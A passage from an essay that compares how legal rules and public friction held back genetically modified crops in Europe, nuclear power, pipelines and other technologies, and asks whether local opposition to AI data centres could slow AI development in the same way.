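Formal rules did follow in Ontario, where opponents contested 37 percent of projects. The province paused offshore wind in 2011, and a new government cancelled more than 700 renewable energy contracts in 2018.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

The European Union approved an insect-resistant maize from Monsanto in 1998. It is still the only genetically modified crop that European farmers grow commercially, mostly in Spain. Campaigners had persuaded much of the public that such crops were unsafe or unnecessary, and British supermarkets began removing genetically modified ingredients from their own-brand food. From late 1998, national governments blocked new approvals, although no law had suspended them.

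The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the delay broke trade rules. The EU had started approving crops again in 2004, but almost all for import rather than farming. In 2015 a new EU law allowed each country to ban cultivation on grounds other than safety, and more than half of member countries used it. The law gave a permanent legal basis to obstruction that had already lasted about seventeen years.

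The plant biotechnology industry moved out of Europe. BASF, a German chemical company, transferred its plant biotechnology headquarters to North Carolina in 2012. Farmers worldwide now plant genetically modified crops on around 200 million hectares, and European livestock eat large amounts of imported soya, most of it genetically modified.

Circumstances also helped European opponents of genetically modified crops. The "mad cow" crisis of 1996 had damaged trust in food regulators. The crops mainly benefited farmers and seed companies, so shoppers gave up very little by refusing them, and supermarkets could remove them without losing customers. AI developers are less vulnerable to this kind of rejection, because many people who worry about chatbots also find them useful.

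### Which of Grace's examples involve friction

Grace listed about ten technologies that she guessed were valuable and that safety or ethical concerns had greatly slowed. She used the list to show that restraint is normal, so she didn't need to separate restraint by law from restraint by public disapproval, but the difference matters to someone choosing between friction and a rule change. The table roughly sorts her main examples.

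| Example | What slowed it | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines against strep A | An American ban on human trials, from the 1970s to the 2000s | Law |
| Biological and nuclear weapons | Treaties and export controls | Law |
| Recreational drugs | Criminal law | Law |
| Cloning or genetically altering people | Bans in many countries and widespread revulsion | Law and stigma |
| Fracking for oil and gas | Bans in some states and countries | Law |
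| Early genetic engineering | Scientists' own pause, followed by guidelines | Voluntary restraint |
| Genetically modified food | Blocked approvals and supermarket boycotts, followed by national bans | Friction, then law |
| Nuclear energy | Lawsuits, regulation, poor productivity and weak demand | Friction, law and economics |
| Geoengineering (deliberately cooling the climate) | Public objections and scientists' reluctance | Stigma and friction |

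Grace is right that people often hold back valuable technologies, but most of the lasting cases depend at least partly on law. A strep A vaccine would be very valuable, since the disease kills about 500,000 people a year by her figure, but one regulator's rule stopped American trials for decades. Friction alone held back few of the technologies on her list. Geoengineering may be one, since Harvard researchers dropped a planned test flight in Sweden in 2021 after environmental groups and the indigenous Saami people objected. But few companies stood to make much money from geoengineering.

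The list also leaves out technologies that spread despite strong opposition, so it can't show how often obstruction works. Even fracking is a doubtful example. France banned it in 2011 and New York in 2014, but American oil production more than doubled between 2008 and 2019, largely because of fracking in states that allowed it.

Temporary pauses in early genetic engineering made research more careful but delayed the industry very little. In 1974 leading scientists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Scientists agreed on precautions at a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975, and most of the work resumed. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed a moratorium on the riskier experiments in 1976. A panel of residents studied the question, and the council allowed the research under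 safety rules in early 1977. Cambridge later became one of the world's largest centres of biotechnology, and its clear rules may even have attracted companies.

Stigma can cross borders more easily than a planning dispute. Grace points out that hardly any country pursues human cloning or genetic alteration, even though they might bring an economic advantage and no global agreement forbids them. If scientists and investors everywhere came to see frontier AI in the same way, moving to another country would not help a developer. But AI is already a normal product with a huge number of users, which human cloning never was.

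### How AI data centres compare

The table compares the cases on five conditions that affected how well obstruction worked.

| Case | Construction time | Possible sites | Demand | Access to capital | Ease of relocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power (new construction stopped for decades) | Six years planned, often more than twelve | Few | Weak after 1973 | Expensive loans | Hard, though coal could replace it |
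| Keystone XL (cancelled) | About two years | One main route | Strong, then weaker after 2014 | Good | Hard for the pipeline, easier for the oil |
| Dakota Access (built) | About one year | One main route | Strong | Good | Hard for the pipeline, easier for the oil |
| Wind farms (many blocked, but the industry grew) | About one year on land | Many | Growing | Usually good, with subsidies | Easy on land |
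| GM crops in Europe (almost none grown) | None, but years of testing and approval | Most farmland | Weak among shoppers | Good | Easy for seed companies |
| AI data centres | One to two years | Many, but fewer with power available soon | Very strong | Excellent for the largest companies | Fairly easy within the US |

AI developers benefit from short construction times. With equal yearly payments and 10 percent interest, interest adds 5 percent to the cost of a two-year project and 29 percent to the cost of a six-year reactor. Opponents also have less time to find a sympathetic judge or elect a new governor before the building opens. But a delay just before opening could be very expensive, because idle chips lose value faster than an idle reactor.

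Data centre developers also benefit from having many possible sites. LILCO couldn't move its half-built reactor, whereas a company that loses a rezoning vote may already own land in another county. A shortage of sites with enough electricity would make data centres more like nuclear plants in this respect.

Demand is probably the most important difference, and it is a strong reason to doubt that obstruction would work as well against AI. Utilities in the 1970s could cancel a reactor and still meet their customers' needs. AI developers in 2026 can't get all the computing power they want, so they have reason to fight for a site or pay for another. If demand for AI fell sharply, they might abandon contested sites much as utilities abandoned reactors.

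The hyperscalers have more money than any regulated utility had in the 1970s. But a company that borrows heavily to build a few large campuses is in a position more like LILCO's. Delay could ruin it, though a richer company could still use the ruined company's data centres.

Developers can also move fairly easily within the United States. Moving abroad is harder at the scale they now need, but the nuclear and GM crop cases show that one country or region can give up a technology while others continue with it. Opponents in the United States would therefore slow AI less than they slowed American construction, unless other countries imposed similar limits.

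Unlike American data centres, nuclear power, Keystone XL and GM crops each depended on approval from a central authority, so one decision could hold up a whole pipeline or industry. The Calvert Cliffs ruling affected 97 reactors because they all needed a licence from the same agency. A county that refuses a data centre affects only that project, as with most wind farms. The Texas grid operator's pause covered hundreds of projects at once, but developers could still build in other states. A federal licence for large data centres would give opponents a single place to intervene, and creating that licence would require a rule change.
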